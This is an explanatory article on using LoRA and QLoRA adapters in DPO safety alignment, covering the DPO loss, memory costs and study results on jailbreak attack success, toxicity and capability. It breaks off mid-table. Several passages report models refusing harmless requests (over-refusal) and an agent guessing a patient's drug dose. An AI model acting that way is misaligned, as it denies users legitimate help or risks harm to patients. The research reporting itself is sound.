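# Low-rank adapters in DPO-style alignment: effects on safety and helpfulness

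## What are low-rank adapters and DPO, and what is being traded?

Alignment is the stage of training that turns a model able to write fluent text into one that behaves as its developers intend, answering ordinary requests well and not helping with harmful ones. A language model is a large collection of numbers called weights, and the direct way to change its behavior is full fine-tuning, which updates all of them. For a model with 7 billion weights, that can take more than 100 gigabytes of GPU memory. Many developers therefore freeze the original weights and train a small set of added ones, called an adapter, most often using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A common way to train the adapter on human judgments is direct preference optimization (DPO).

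Adapters save memory, which is a good reason to use them, but they also limit how training can change the model. That limit might weaken the safety training, protect the model's other abilities from it, or do some of both. Most of the evidence comes from open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Much of it concerns supervised training on refusals rather than DPO, and the two do not always produce the same results.

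### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with answers, and each training step makes those answers slightly more probable. Refusal training is SFT on harmful requests paired with safe responses or refusals. Such data contains no examples of bad responses.

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked as chosen and one as rejected. For example, the prompt might ask how to break into a parked car. The chosen response declines and suggests a locksmith, while the rejected one gives instructions. Many of the pairs in this literature come from two public datasets. HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, has separate helpful and harmless parts, and BeaverTails attaches a safety label to each response as well as a preference. *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024)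 notes that many of the "harmless" responses in HH-RLHF just decline to answer, while those in BeaverTails tend to explain more, a difference that matters for helpfulness.

The older recipe for learning from such pairs, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two steps. The developer first trains a separate reward model to score responses the way people do, then trains the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting away from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to drop the reward model. Their derivation is short. The problem "maximize reward r minus β times the drift" has an exact solution, in which the best model's probability for a response y to a given prompt is the starting model's probability, scaled up or down by the reward:

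$$\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\; e^{\,r(y)/\beta} \,/\, Z$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and Z is a normalizing sum over every possible response to that prompt, far too many to add up. Turned around, the same equation expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities:

$$r(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \log Z\big]$$

The standard statistical model of preferences, named after Bradley and Terry, makes the chance that a person prefers one response over another depend only on the difference between their rewards. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z, and it cancels. Training then amounts to making the recorded preferences as likely as possible:

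$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\,\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

In this loss:

- $y_w$ is the chosen response (w for "winner") and $y_l$ the rejected one, both to the same prompt.
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights θ, gives to the whole response y after reading the prompt.
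- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the same probability under the reference model, the frozen starting model against which DPO measures change. Rafailov and colleagues use the SFT model for this when they have it.
- Δ(y) is the log-ratio of the two, which is how far training has raised or lowered the log-probability of y.
- σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1.
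- β is a positive constant that sets how strongly training discourages departures from the reference model.

Before the first training step, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero, σ(0) is 0.5, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 nats (units of natural logarithm) and lowers that of the rejected response by 3. The chosen response is now about 7 times as likely as before, and the rejected one is about one-twentieth as likely. With β = 0.1, the quantity inside σ is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is 0.622, the loss falls to about 0.474.

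Only the gap of 5 nats enters this calculation. The loss would also be 0.474 if the chosen response's log-probability fell by 1 nat and the rejected response's fell by 6, so DPO can reduce its loss while both responses become less likely. A larger β lets the model reach the same loss while staying closer to its starting point. At β = 0.5, a gap of 1 nat gives a loss of 0.474, while β = 0.1 requires a gap of 5. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation of a widely used training library, also gives 0.1 as the default.

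Each pair changes the weights in proportion to a factor that reflects how badly the model still orders the pair. This factor starts at 0.5 for every pair, has dropped to 0.378 in the example, and shrinks toward zero as the gap grows. When Rafailov and colleagues tried plain "unlikelihood" training, which raises the probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones without this factor, the model's summaries of forum posts collapsed into the word "when" repeated over and over.

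### How LoRA changes a weight matrix

Nothing in the DPO loss fixes which weights training may change. Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, and full fine-tuning lets every entry of every matrix move. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to freeze each matrix W and add to it the product of two thin ones:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is a small number such as 8, 16 or 64. The layer passes its input through both W and BA and adds the two outputs. The change to W can point in at most r independent directions, however long training runs. The layer scales BA by α/r, and dividing by r keeps the size of the change roughly comparable across ranks. With the common setting of r = 16 and α = 32, the layer doubles BA before adding it.

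A 4096 by 4096 matrix, a typical size in a 7-billion-parameter model, has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, B and A have 65,536 entries each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.78 percent of the original. Rank 32 would double that.

Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the product BA is zero and the adapted model is initially identical to the original. The DPO loss on the first step is therefore 0.693, as it is with full fine-tuning. The two methods differ in which changes to the weights they can make.

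The method is based on the hypothesis that adapting a trained model takes only a low-rank change. Hu and colleagues found that rank 1 or 2 could be enough on GPT-3, whose matrices are up to 12,288 wide, but they tested tasks such as turning questions into database queries and summarizing conversations, not safety training. They also attached adapters only to the attention matrices, the part of each layer that moves information between words, whereas many developers now adapt every large matrix in the model.

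*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reduced memory use further by storing the frozen base model at about 4 bits per weight instead of 16. It splits the weights into blocks of 64 and rounds each weight to one of 16 levels, spaced to suit the bell-shaped distribution that trained weights usually follow. Each block also needs a scaling constant, and compressing these constants cuts their overhead from 0.5 to 0.127 bits per weight. To use a matrix, the software converts its weights back to 16 bits, multiplies, and discards the converted copy. Gradients, which determine how training changes each weight, flow back through the frozen matrices to the adapter, and only the adapter changes.

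The adapter stays in 16-bit precision. People often get this wrong. *Harnessing Earnings Reports for Stock Predictions* (2024), for example, describes QLoRA as reducing the low-rank matrices to 4 bits. That would save very little memory. In Dettmers and colleagues' breakdown for a 7B model, the 4-bit base takes up 5,048 MB and the LoRA weights take up 26 MB.

### What the adapter saves in DPO

Weights take up only a small part of the memory needed for training. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on training memory, counts 16 bytes per parameter for the usual Adam set-up: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient and 12 for optimizer state. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) uses the same count and splits the 12 bytes into a 4-byte high-precision copy of the weight and 8 bytes of Adam statistics. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs 14 GB for weights, 14 GB for gradients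 and 84 GB for optimizer state. DPO also needs a frozen reference model, which adds another 14 GB.

With LoRA, only the adapter needs gradients and optimizer state. Suppose the adapter has 70 million parameters, 1 percent of the model and slightly more than in the rank-16 example above. At 16 bytes per parameter, it needs 1.1 GB. The reference model needs no extra memory, because it is the base model with the adapter switched off. The *disable_adapter* function in one fine-tuning library exists partly for this purpose. The software runs each pair once with the adapter on to get $\pi_\theta$ and once with it off to get $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

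| Memory for DPO on a 7B model, in GB | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 14 | 14 (frozen) | about 5 (frozen) |
| Adapter weights | none | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Gradients | 14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Optimizer state | 84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Separate reference model | 14 | none | none |
| Total | 126 | about 15 | about 6 |

These totals leave out activations, the intermediate results that training must keep in memory, which grow with the length and number of texts in a batch. The 16-byte count is also a convention, and some set-ups use less memory. Dettmers and colleagues report that fully fine-tuning a 65B model takes more than 780 GB, or about 12 bytes per parameter.

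Most of the memory saving comes from the optimizer state. Adapters also save 14 GB by not needing a separate reference model, but full fine-tuning can save this too, because Hugging Face's trainer can compute all the reference probabilities before training and then unload the reference model.

If the developer also used LoRA for the earlier SFT stage and keeps training the same adapter, switching it off recovers the model from before SFT, which is the wrong reference. An older version of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation describes ways to avoid this. The developer can merge the SFT adapter into the base model and add a new one, or load the SFT adapter twice under different names, train one copy and keep the other as the reference. Merging is awkward with QLoRA because the merged model then has to be compressed to 4 bits again.

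The reported hardware requirements are consistent with the arithmetic. Hu and colleagues cut training memory for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned a 65B model in 24 hours on a single 48 GB GPU, using SFT on instructions and conversations but no DPO. *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* reports more than 300 experiments with SFT and DPO on 7B models, all on one 40 GB GPU. Each run used about 11,000 examples, in 700 steps of 16. A university group can afford that many runs, which helps explain why so much of the research on alignment trade-offs uses adapters.

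LoRA reduces computation less than it reduces memory use. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) counts the multiplications for a square matrix of width N. Full fine-tuning takes N² for the forward pass, N² to carry the gradient back to earlier layers, and N² to compute the gradient for the matrix itself. LoRA still does the first two but replaces the third with a much smaller step for A and B, for a total of 2N² + 6Nr instead of 3N². At N = 4096 and r = 16, LoRA needs 67 percent as many multiplications as full fine-tuning. DPO's pass through the reference model adds N² to both totals, which raises the share to about 76 percent unless the developer computes the reference probabilities once and reuses them. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues measured 43.1 tokens per second per GPU with LoRA and 32.5 with full fine-tuning, so LoRA took about a quarter less time to process the same data.

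Adapters are also easy to handle once trained. An adapter file takes up a few megabytes, while a full model takes several gigabytes, according to Hugging Face's *PEFT Integration* guide. A developer can add BA to W, after which the model runs exactly as fast as before, and can subtract BA to restore the original. Earlier kinds of adapter inserted extra layers that could not be merged into W, and in Hu and colleagues' tests on a GPT-2 model they slowed single short inputs by 20 to 30 percent. A server can also keep one base model in memory with many adapters and answer requests for all of them in the same batch.

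A developer can therefore ship a safety fix as a small separate file. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) call such adapters "plug-and-play" patches and train another one after each round of attacks on the model. Because the file is separate, anyone who has an open model's base weights can run them without the patch.

### Measuring safety, helpfulness and capability

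Harmlessness means how rarely a model gives harmful output. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts that draw an unsafe response, so lower is safer. Many of the prompts are jailbreaks, requests worded to slip past safety training, for instance by wrapping the question in a story. Mou and colleagues use three jailbreak collections, WildJailbreak, SG-Bench and SaladBench. Other studies score the toxicity of the model's text. *A Deep Dive* uses both measures. It scores toxicity on the 1,000 most severe prompts from RealToxicity and measures attack success on 200 harmful questions from DangerousQA. For DangerousQA it reports 100 minus the attack success rate, so higher is safer, unlike in papers that report the rate itself.

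Helpfulness is how well a model serves legitimate requests. Researchers mostly measure it by having a strong model judge the answers. AlpacaEval has 805 questions and reports how often the judge prefers the tested model's answer to one from GPT-4. MT-Bench scores replies in short dialogues on a scale up to 10.

General capability covers knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and code, where answers are right or wrong. MMLU tests knowledge across 57 subjects, Big-Bench Hard has 23 difficult reasoning tasks, MATH-500 has 500 mathematics problems, and HumanEval tests the writing of short programs. Some papers do not separate capability from helpfulness; *A Deep Dive*, for example, counts MMLU and Big-Bench Hard as measures of helpfulness. The distinction is useful because Dettmers and colleagues found that strong MMLU scores did not imply strong chatbot performance, or the reverse.

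Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a stuck computer process. The best-known test for it is XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that look dangerous. A safety result is hard to interpret without a test like this, because a model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero.

Over-refusal can also look like lost ability, because tests mark refusals as wrong answers. In experiments by Mou and colleagues, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters fell from 54.5 to 9.3 percent on MMLU after full fine-tuning by refusal training on safety data alone. MMLU questions have four options, so blind guessing would score about 25 percent. A score of 9.3 suggests that the model had largely stopped giving usable answers, regardless of how much ability it retained. The researchers also read outputs from models trained this way and found frequent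 refusals of harmless instructions.

### Frontiers, and two comparisons that people confuse

With at least two things to measure, "better" needs a definition. Here are four invented models:

| Model | Attack success rate (lower is safer) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| A, before alignment | 40% | 70 |
| B | 10% | 69 |
| C | 2% | 60 |
| D | 15% | 65 |

Model D is a poor choice whatever one's priorities, because B is both safer and more capable. Models A, B and C form the frontier, meaning that no other tested model is both safer and more capable than any one of them. The choice among these three depends on how much one values safety relative to capability. Moving from A to B gains 30 points of safety and loses 1 point of capability, which most developers would accept. Moving from B to C gains 8 points of safety and loses 9 of capability, and the developers of a children's tutoring service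 and of a coding tool might well choose differently. If someone now trains a model E with an attack success rate of 8 percent and a capability score of 71, it will be safer and more capable than both A and B, so those two will drop out and the frontier will have improved. A claim that adapters offer a better trade-off should mean that they improve the frontier in this way, by reaching combinations of safety and capability that full fine-tuning cannot.

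Claims about adapters often blur two comparisons. One sets a model after alignment against the same model before it and measures what alignment cost. The other sets an adapter against full fine-tuning on the same data and measures what the choice of method cost. Mou and colleagues report both for DPO on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba that had already been through instruction training. All the DPO runs in this table used safety data only:

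| Qwen2.5-7B | WildJailbreak attack success rate | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 40.05% | 71.2% |
| After DPO with LoRA | 29.40% | 71.6% |
| After DPO with full fine-tuning | 15.95% | 66.4% |

Attacks succeeded less often against the model with the adapter than against the starting model. Its mathematics score rose by 0.4 points, but that is only two problems out of 500 and not a meaningful difference. The adapter achieved less than half of the safety gain from full fine-tuning, but scored about five points higher in mathematics. It is therefore fair to say of this run both that LoRA preserved capability and that it gave weaker safety than full fine-tuning.

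Neither aligned model beats the other on both columns, so both are on the frontier of this small table. One run per method is not enough to tell whether adapters improve the frontier. Either method might have matched the other's results if full fine-tuning had used a gentler setting or the adapter had been trained harder. Using identical settings would not make the comparison fair, since LoRA usually needs a learning rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning.

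## What happened when 7B models were aligned with adapters and DPO?

Megh Thakkar and colleagues presented *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in August 2024. The study framed the question, but it included no full fine-tuning. It examined how the data, the training method and the starting model affect helpfulness and harmlessness when a developer has the resources to train only an adapter. Newer models have long since replaced the four used in the study, so the scores are now mostly of historical interest. The conclusions have held up better, though later work contradicts some of them.

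### Four models and two kinds of pairs

Two of the starting models, LLaMA-1 and Mistral-7b, were pretrained only to continue text. The other two, Vicuna-v1.3 and Mistral-7b-Instruct, were instruction-tuned versions of the same models, meaning they had also been through SFT on requests and good answers.

Thakkar and colleagues trained each model with SFT or DPO, on either harmless pairs or helpful pairs. BeaverTails isn't divided this way, so they built the two sets from its labels. For harmless pairs, they took prompts with one safe and one unsafe response and marked the safe one as chosen. For helpful pairs, they marked the response annotators preferred as chosen, regardless of its safety label, so some chosen responses may be unsafe. SFT used only the chosen responses.

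Each run's 700 steps cover about a quarter of the harmless pairs in each dataset, but less than 4 percent of the 297,394 helpful pairs from BeaverTails. The researchers ran five random seeds per experiment. They used QLoRA on both datasets, but their published LoRA results cover only BeaverTails.

The results tables cover AlpacaEval, MMLU, Big-Bench Hard and toxicity, but leave out attack success on DangerousQA. The toxicity score comes from a small classifier that reads a prompt and a response and produces a number, positive for non-toxic text and negative for toxic text. In an example on Hugging Face's *ToxicityModel* page, someone asks for insults to use against a brother. A polite refusal scores 9.6, and a list of insults scores −7.3.

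Differences between high scores on this scale matter less than they seem to. By the classifier's estimate, a text that scores 2.2 has a 90 percent chance of being non-toxic, and one that scores 5.1 has a 99.4 percent chance. The classifier also gives refusals high scores, and the study did not test for over-refusal.

### Harmless pairs against helpful pairs

These results are for DPO with LoRA on BeaverTails. The paper's tables include starting scores for the two Mistral models, except on AlpacaEval.

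| Model and training pairs | Toxicity score (higher is safer) | AlpacaEval win rate | MMLU | Big-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b-Instruct, before | 1.27 | not given | 53.5% | 38.5% |
| Mistral-7b-Instruct, harmless | 5.12 | 13.7% | 52.2% | 38.4% |
| Mistral-7b-Instruct, helpful | 2.21 | 19.0% | 52.9% | 37.9% |
| Vicuna, harmless | 5.37 | 13.3% | 45.4% | 33.2% |
| Vicuna, helpful | 3.23 | 20.4% | 45.3% | 33.5% |
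| Mistral-7b, before | 1.26 | not given | 59.0% | 39.5% |
| Mistral-7b, harmless | 0.64 | 5.9% | 58.5% | 41.3% |
| Mistral-7b, helpful | −9.37 | 6.0% | 59.4% | 41.5% |
| LLaMA-1, harmless | 3.20 | 1.0% | 32.3% | 30.8% |
| LLaMA-1, helpful | 1.59 | 3.0% | 33.0% | 32.0% |

For both instruction-tuned models, training on harmless pairs gave the safer model, and training on helpful pairs gave the one with the higher AlpacaEval win rate. On Mistral-7b-Instruct, using harmless pairs instead of helpful ones raised the toxicity score by 2.9 and lowered the win rate by 5.3 points. On Vicuna, it raised the toxicity score by 2.1 and lowered the win rate by 7.2 points. LLaMA-1 follows the same pattern, but its win rates are too low to support much of a conclusion, since 1 percent is only 8 of the 805 questions.

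Training on harmless pairs barely changed Mistral-7b-Instruct's knowledge or reasoning, lowering its MMLU score by 1.3 points and leaving its Big-Bench Hard score unchanged. But the resulting model gave less satisfying answers to open-ended requests than the model trained on helpful pairs. Without a starting score for AlpacaEval, we cannot tell whether harmless pairs made the answers worse or improved them less than helpful pairs did.

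A gap of 5.3 points is 43 questions, too many to be explained by the choice of questions, but variation between training runs is harder to rule out. The tables show no error bars, and each win rate in the LoRA table probably comes from a single run. All 16 equal a whole number of wins out of 801 to 805 questions (19.006 percent is 153 out of 805, for example), which would rarely happen with averages over five seeds.

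### When DPO damaged the model

The most dramatic result came from HH-RLHF. These are Big-Bench Hard scores after training on harmless pairs with QLoRA:

| Training on harmless pairs | Mistral-7b | Mistral-7b-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 38.5% |
| SFT on HH-RLHF | 40.2% | 35.6% |
| DPO on HH-RLHF | 14.9% | 37.8% |
| SFT on BeaverTails | 40.9% | 36.6% |
| DPO on BeaverTails | 40.2% | 39.2% |

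After DPO on the harmless half of HH-RLHF, the pretrained Mistral-7b lost more than 60 percent of its Big-Bench Hard score. Its MMLU score fell from 59.0 to 48.4 percent, and it won only 0.5 percent of AlpacaEval comparisons. The instruction-tuned version lost less than a point on either Big-Bench Hard or MMLU after training on the same data. DPO on the helpful half did not cause a similar drop in the pretrained model, which scored 39.7 percent on Big-Bench Hard. The collapse therefore depended on the combination of starting model, method and data. LLaMA-1, also a pretrained model, had a milder drop, scoring 22.3 percent on Big-Bench Hard after DPO on the harmless half, compared with 31.6 percent after SFT.

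Meanwhile the toxicity score of the damaged Mistral-7b improved from 1.26 to 3.20. Judged by that number alone, the run was a success.

The dataset is part of the explanation. For *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 of the conversations that annotators had preferred in the harmless half of HH-RLHF. Only 11.8 percent were acceptable, meaning the assistant declined or explained the problem. In 44.5 percent, the assistant failed to answer, for instance by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7 percent were harmful, and annotators picked them because the alternative was worse. DPO on such pairs often rewards a model for failing to answer.

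Chehbouni and colleagues then trained three older models on the full dataset, using SFT followed by DPO. GPT-2 large refused 61 percent of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but also 34 percent of the safe ones. When they trained it on only the helpful half, it refused almost none of either. The word "sorry" appeared in 20 percent of outputs after training on the full dataset and 0.1 percent after training on the helpful half, often as part of a claim not to understand the question.

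Low-quality chosen responses cannot be the full explanation, because SFT on the same responses did not lower Mistral-7b's Big-Bench Hard score. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model does not distinguish well between good and bad responses. DPO relies on the model itself instead of a separate reward model, so it may work poorly on a model that has not been trained to answer requests. They did not test this idea.

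DPO on BeaverTails caused a different failure in the same pretrained model. The model remained capable, but its toxicity score fell to about −9.4 after training on helpful pairs, below the score for the list of insults. Unsafe chosen responses might explain some of this, but Mistral-7b-Instruct ended at 2.2 after training on the same pairs. The LoRA and QLoRA runs scored −9.369 and −9.375, so close that the classifier may have been near the bottom of its range. Or the model may have been producing broken text for these prompts, although it still gave correct answers on Big-Bench Hard.

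A check on text quality would help to separate these possibilities. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) applies DPO to pretrained models, including Mistral-7b, and provides such a check by reporting perplexity alongside toxicity. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so it rises when training has damaged the model's general language ability.

Better data could improve both the helpfulness and safety of an instruction-tuned model. After DPO with QLoRA on harmless pairs from HH-RLHF, Mistral-7b-Instruct won 4.7 percent of AlpacaEval comparisons and scored 2.7 for toxicity. With pairs from BeaverTails, it won 13.0 percent and scored 3.5, which is better on both measures. Thakkar and colleagues attribute this to more informative safe responses in BeaverTails, but the datasets also differ in form, since HH-RLHF contains conversations of several turns and BeaverTails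 contains single questions.

Vicuna showed little benefit, with the two sets of harmless pairs giving almost identical results. With HH-RLHF, harmless pairs also gave Vicuna a higher win rate than helpful pairs (9.6 percent versus 8.6 percent), the reverse of the usual pattern.

### LoRA and QLoRA did not always agree

Thakkar and colleagues report similar trends and performance for LoRA and QLoRA. This is roughly right for the capability tests, where scores differed by less than 3 points and usually by less than 1.5. Vicuna scored slightly higher with QLoRA, reaching 35.8 percent on Big-Bench Hard after DPO on harmless pairs, compared with 33.2 percent with LoRA.

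The AlpacaEval results differ much more. LoRA had a higher win rate than QLoRA in 14 of the 16 matched comparisons on BeaverTails. The largest gap was for Vicuna after DPO on helpful pairs, with win rates of 20.4 percent for LoRA and 11.9 percent for QLoRA. The trade-off also looks smaller with QLoRA. Using harmless pairs instead of helpful ones lowered Mistral-7b-Instruct's win rate by 2.3 points with QLoRA and 5.3 with LoRA, and Vicuna's by 2.0 points with QLoRA and 7.2 with LoRA.

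Compressing the frozen weights to 4 bits may have hurt the quality of open-ended answers in ways that multiple-choice and short-answer tests miss. A difference in how the researchers ran the two sets of evaluations could also produce this pattern. Either way, anyone quoting the size of the trade-off from this study should name the table it comes from.

Safety also differed between LoRA and QLoRA. After DPO on harmless pairs, the pretrained Mistral-7b scored 0.6 with LoRA and −3.7 with QLoRA, on opposite sides of the classifier's threshold between toxic and non-toxic. Mistral-7b-Instruct scored 5.1 with LoRA and 3.5 with QLoRA.

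### SFT and DPO under different settings

The study's best-known advice is to use SFT on pretrained models and DPO on instruction-tuned ones, and to apply DPO only after SFT. It also concludes that models trained with DPO follow explicit preferences such as harmlessness more faithfully than models trained with SFT.

The LoRA results fit this advice well. On AlpacaEval, DPO beat SFT in all four comparisons that started from an instruction-tuned model and lost all four that started from a pretrained one. After training on harmless pairs, Mistral-7b-Instruct scored 5.1 for toxicity with DPO and 2.0 with SFT, while Vicuna scored 5.4 with DPO and 2.0 with SFT.

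But the two methods also used different adapters:

| Setting | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Rank r | 64 | 16 |
| α | 16 | 32 |
| Scaling factor α/r | 0.25 | 2 |
| Learning rate | 0.0002, constant | 0.00005, decreasing |
| Matrices with an adapter | 2 per layer, both in attention | all 7 large ones per layer |

On LLaMA-1, these settings train about 34 million weights for SFT and 40 million for DPO, but the SFT adapter changes only part of the attention mechanism in each layer. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA confined to attention does worse than LoRA on all the matrices, even with the same number of trained weights. The SFT runs may therefore have been at a disadvantage because of where the adapter was placed rather than SFT itself. The collapse of Mistral-7b is also harder to interpret, since the DPO adapter could change parts of the network that the SFT adapter could not.

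Thakkar and colleagues tuned rank and α separately for each method, choosing the values that worked best on held-out alignment data. They searched ranks of 32 to 128 for SFT and 8 to 32 for DPO, so the searches overlapped only at 32. The paper's list of settings does not include β.

One method can appear better than another only because of the settings used. *Learning Rate Matters* compares nine LoRA variants with standard LoRA and finds that their best results are within 1 to 2 percent of one another when each uses a suitable learning rate. These experiments do not compare SFT with DPO, but they are a good reason to distrust rankings based on one configuration per method.

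Later results count against the claim about harmlessness. Mou and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for a newer model, Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.3, on safety-only data. DPO reduced the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 56.7 to 40.0 percent, while refusal training reduced it to 7.2 percent. On Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell from 18.3 percent to 11.2 with DPO and 0.5 with refusal training. Refusal training lowered dialogue quality somewhat more than DPO did, with the Mistral model scoring 6.20 on MT-Bench after refusal training and 6.53 after DPO.

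Mou and colleagues trained on jailbreak prompts and tested on other jailbreaks, whereas Thakkar and colleagues scored the toxicity of generated text. DPO may well be better at removing toxic language from an instruction-tuned model, but the 2024 conclusion that DPO makes models more harmless than SFT does no longer holds as a general rule.

### Does SFT have to come first?

The advice to run SFT before DPO has more support. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) reports that DPO on a fixed dataset often fails to beat SFT by itself and needs an SFT-trained model to work well.

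A small test by Pant (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, points the same way for safety data. Pant used HH-RLHF and OPT-350M, a pretrained model with 350 million parameters, and trained LoRA adapters for DPO. A reward model then judged 50 responses for harmlessness and 50 for helpfulness:

| OPT-350M | Harmless responses out of 50 | Helpful responses out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
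| Before training | 21 | 11 |
| DPO only | 18 | 23 |
| SFT only | 24 | 28 |
| SFT, then DPO | 22 | 33 |

Combining SFT and DPO gave the best average, but SFT alone was more harmless. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which lists the combination as best on every measure. The results are weak evidence because differences of two or three responses could easily be due to chance, and SFT ran for twice as many passes over the data as DPO.

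DPO can also work without SFT when the task is simple enough. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, trained GPT-2 to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. DPO alone reached 89.5 percent accuracy, SFT alone 89.9, and SFT followed by DPO 90.1. Each preference pair used the right label as the chosen response and the wrong label as the rejected one, so DPO received nearly the same information as SFT. Writing a safe and useful answer is a much more open task, so these results are weak evidence of how well DPO alone would work for it.

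Instruction tuning does not guarantee a gain from DPO either. In *SHARD*, Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used DPO on HH-RLHF as a baseline for seven instruction-tuned models with up to 70 billion parameters. They judged helpfulness on sensitive prompts, where models tend to refuse too much. DPO significantly improved only the two Llama models. For Phi-4 and Qwen3.5-27B, the judge significantly preferred the original responses, and the other three models showed no significant change. DPO did not make any of the models less safe. A model that already answers well may have little left to learn from a dataset whose preferred responses are often failures.

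### The trade-off reappears in agents

The trade-off between harmless and helpful pairs also appeared in a very different setting. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) applied DPO with LoRA to four newer models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models acted as agents, carrying out tasks with simulated software tools, and received separate scores from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness.

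The safe response in these tasks is rarely a refusal. In one, a user asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of a diabetes drug without giving the new dose. Before training, Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and entered it in the record, scoring 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After DPO on safety pairs, it asked for the new dose and scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

Across all the training runs, models that gained more safety lost more helpfulness, and the relationship was roughly linear (R² = 0.77). Plaut also trained models on pairs selected for the average of their safety and helpfulness scores. These models fell elsewhere on the same line, even though the training data included examples from models that were both safe and helpful. The combined dataset was much smaller than the others, which may partly explain this. The order of training also mattered. Models kept 84 percent of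 their safety gain after later training on helpfulness, but almost none of their helpfulness gain after later training on safety.

None of this shows that adapters cause the trade-off. Thakkar and colleagues cite earlier work from Anthropic that found tension between helpfulness and harmlessness using RLHF and full fine-tuning. They compared adapters only with each other, so full fine-tuning on the same pairs might have produced a larger, smaller or equal gap. Plaut planned a small set of full fine-tuning runs to settle this for agents, but did not have enough GPU memory. Ranks of 16 and 64 gave roughly the same results, which is some evidence that the adapter's limited rank was not responsible.

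## Do adapters preserve more capability than full fine-tuning?

Plaut lacked the GPU memory to compare adapters with full fine-tuning. Mou and colleagues, who had eight 96 GB GPUs, trained the same models on the same safety data with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, using DPO and refusal training. When the data contained only safety examples, LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on every capability test for every model, but it was less safe on every jailbreak test. The trade-off between capability and safety varied a great deal from model to model.

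### Four models, same safety data

The safety data came from SafeEdit, a collection of harmful questions wrapped in jailbreak prompts. Mou and colleagues used about 4,000 examples from its training set, which covers nine kinds of harm and 15 kinds of attack. Each prompt comes with a safe response written by GPT-4 and an unsafe one, so they used the same data for both refusal training and DPO.

The four starting models had all been through instruction training already. For each one, the researchers ran three versions of both DPO and refusal training:

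- full fine-tuning on the safety data alone
- full fine-tuning on a mix of the safety data and 12,000 general examples
- LoRA on the safety data alone

The general examples for DPO were preference pairs from the helpful part of HH-RLHF. Those for refusal training came from OpenOrca, a large set of instructions with answers from GPT-4. No LoRA run used mixed data.

These are the DPO results. Higher is better in the first four columns. The last three give attack success rates (in percent) on jailbreak tests, so lower is safer.

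| Model and DPO run | MMLU | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MT-Bench | WildJailbreak | SG-Bench | SaladBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B**, before | 70.43 | 71.2 | 80.9 | 7.65 | 40.05 | 36.63 | 34.46 |
| Full, safety-only | 69.98 | 66.4 | 80.6 | 7.64 | 15.95 | 1.40 | 2.74 |
| Full, mixed | 70.50 | 69.2 | 82.6 | 7.66 | 29.95 | 10.46 | 11.74 |
| LoRA, safety-only | 70.20 | 71.6 | 81.5 | 7.71 | 29.40 | 15.11 | 15.80 |
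| **Qwen2.5-14B**, before | 75.49 | 74.8 | 81.2 | 8.17 | 29.55 | 13.30 | 22.86 |
| Full, safety-only | 68.79 | 74.0 | 70.2 | 8.26 | 12.05 | 0.98 | 2.14 |
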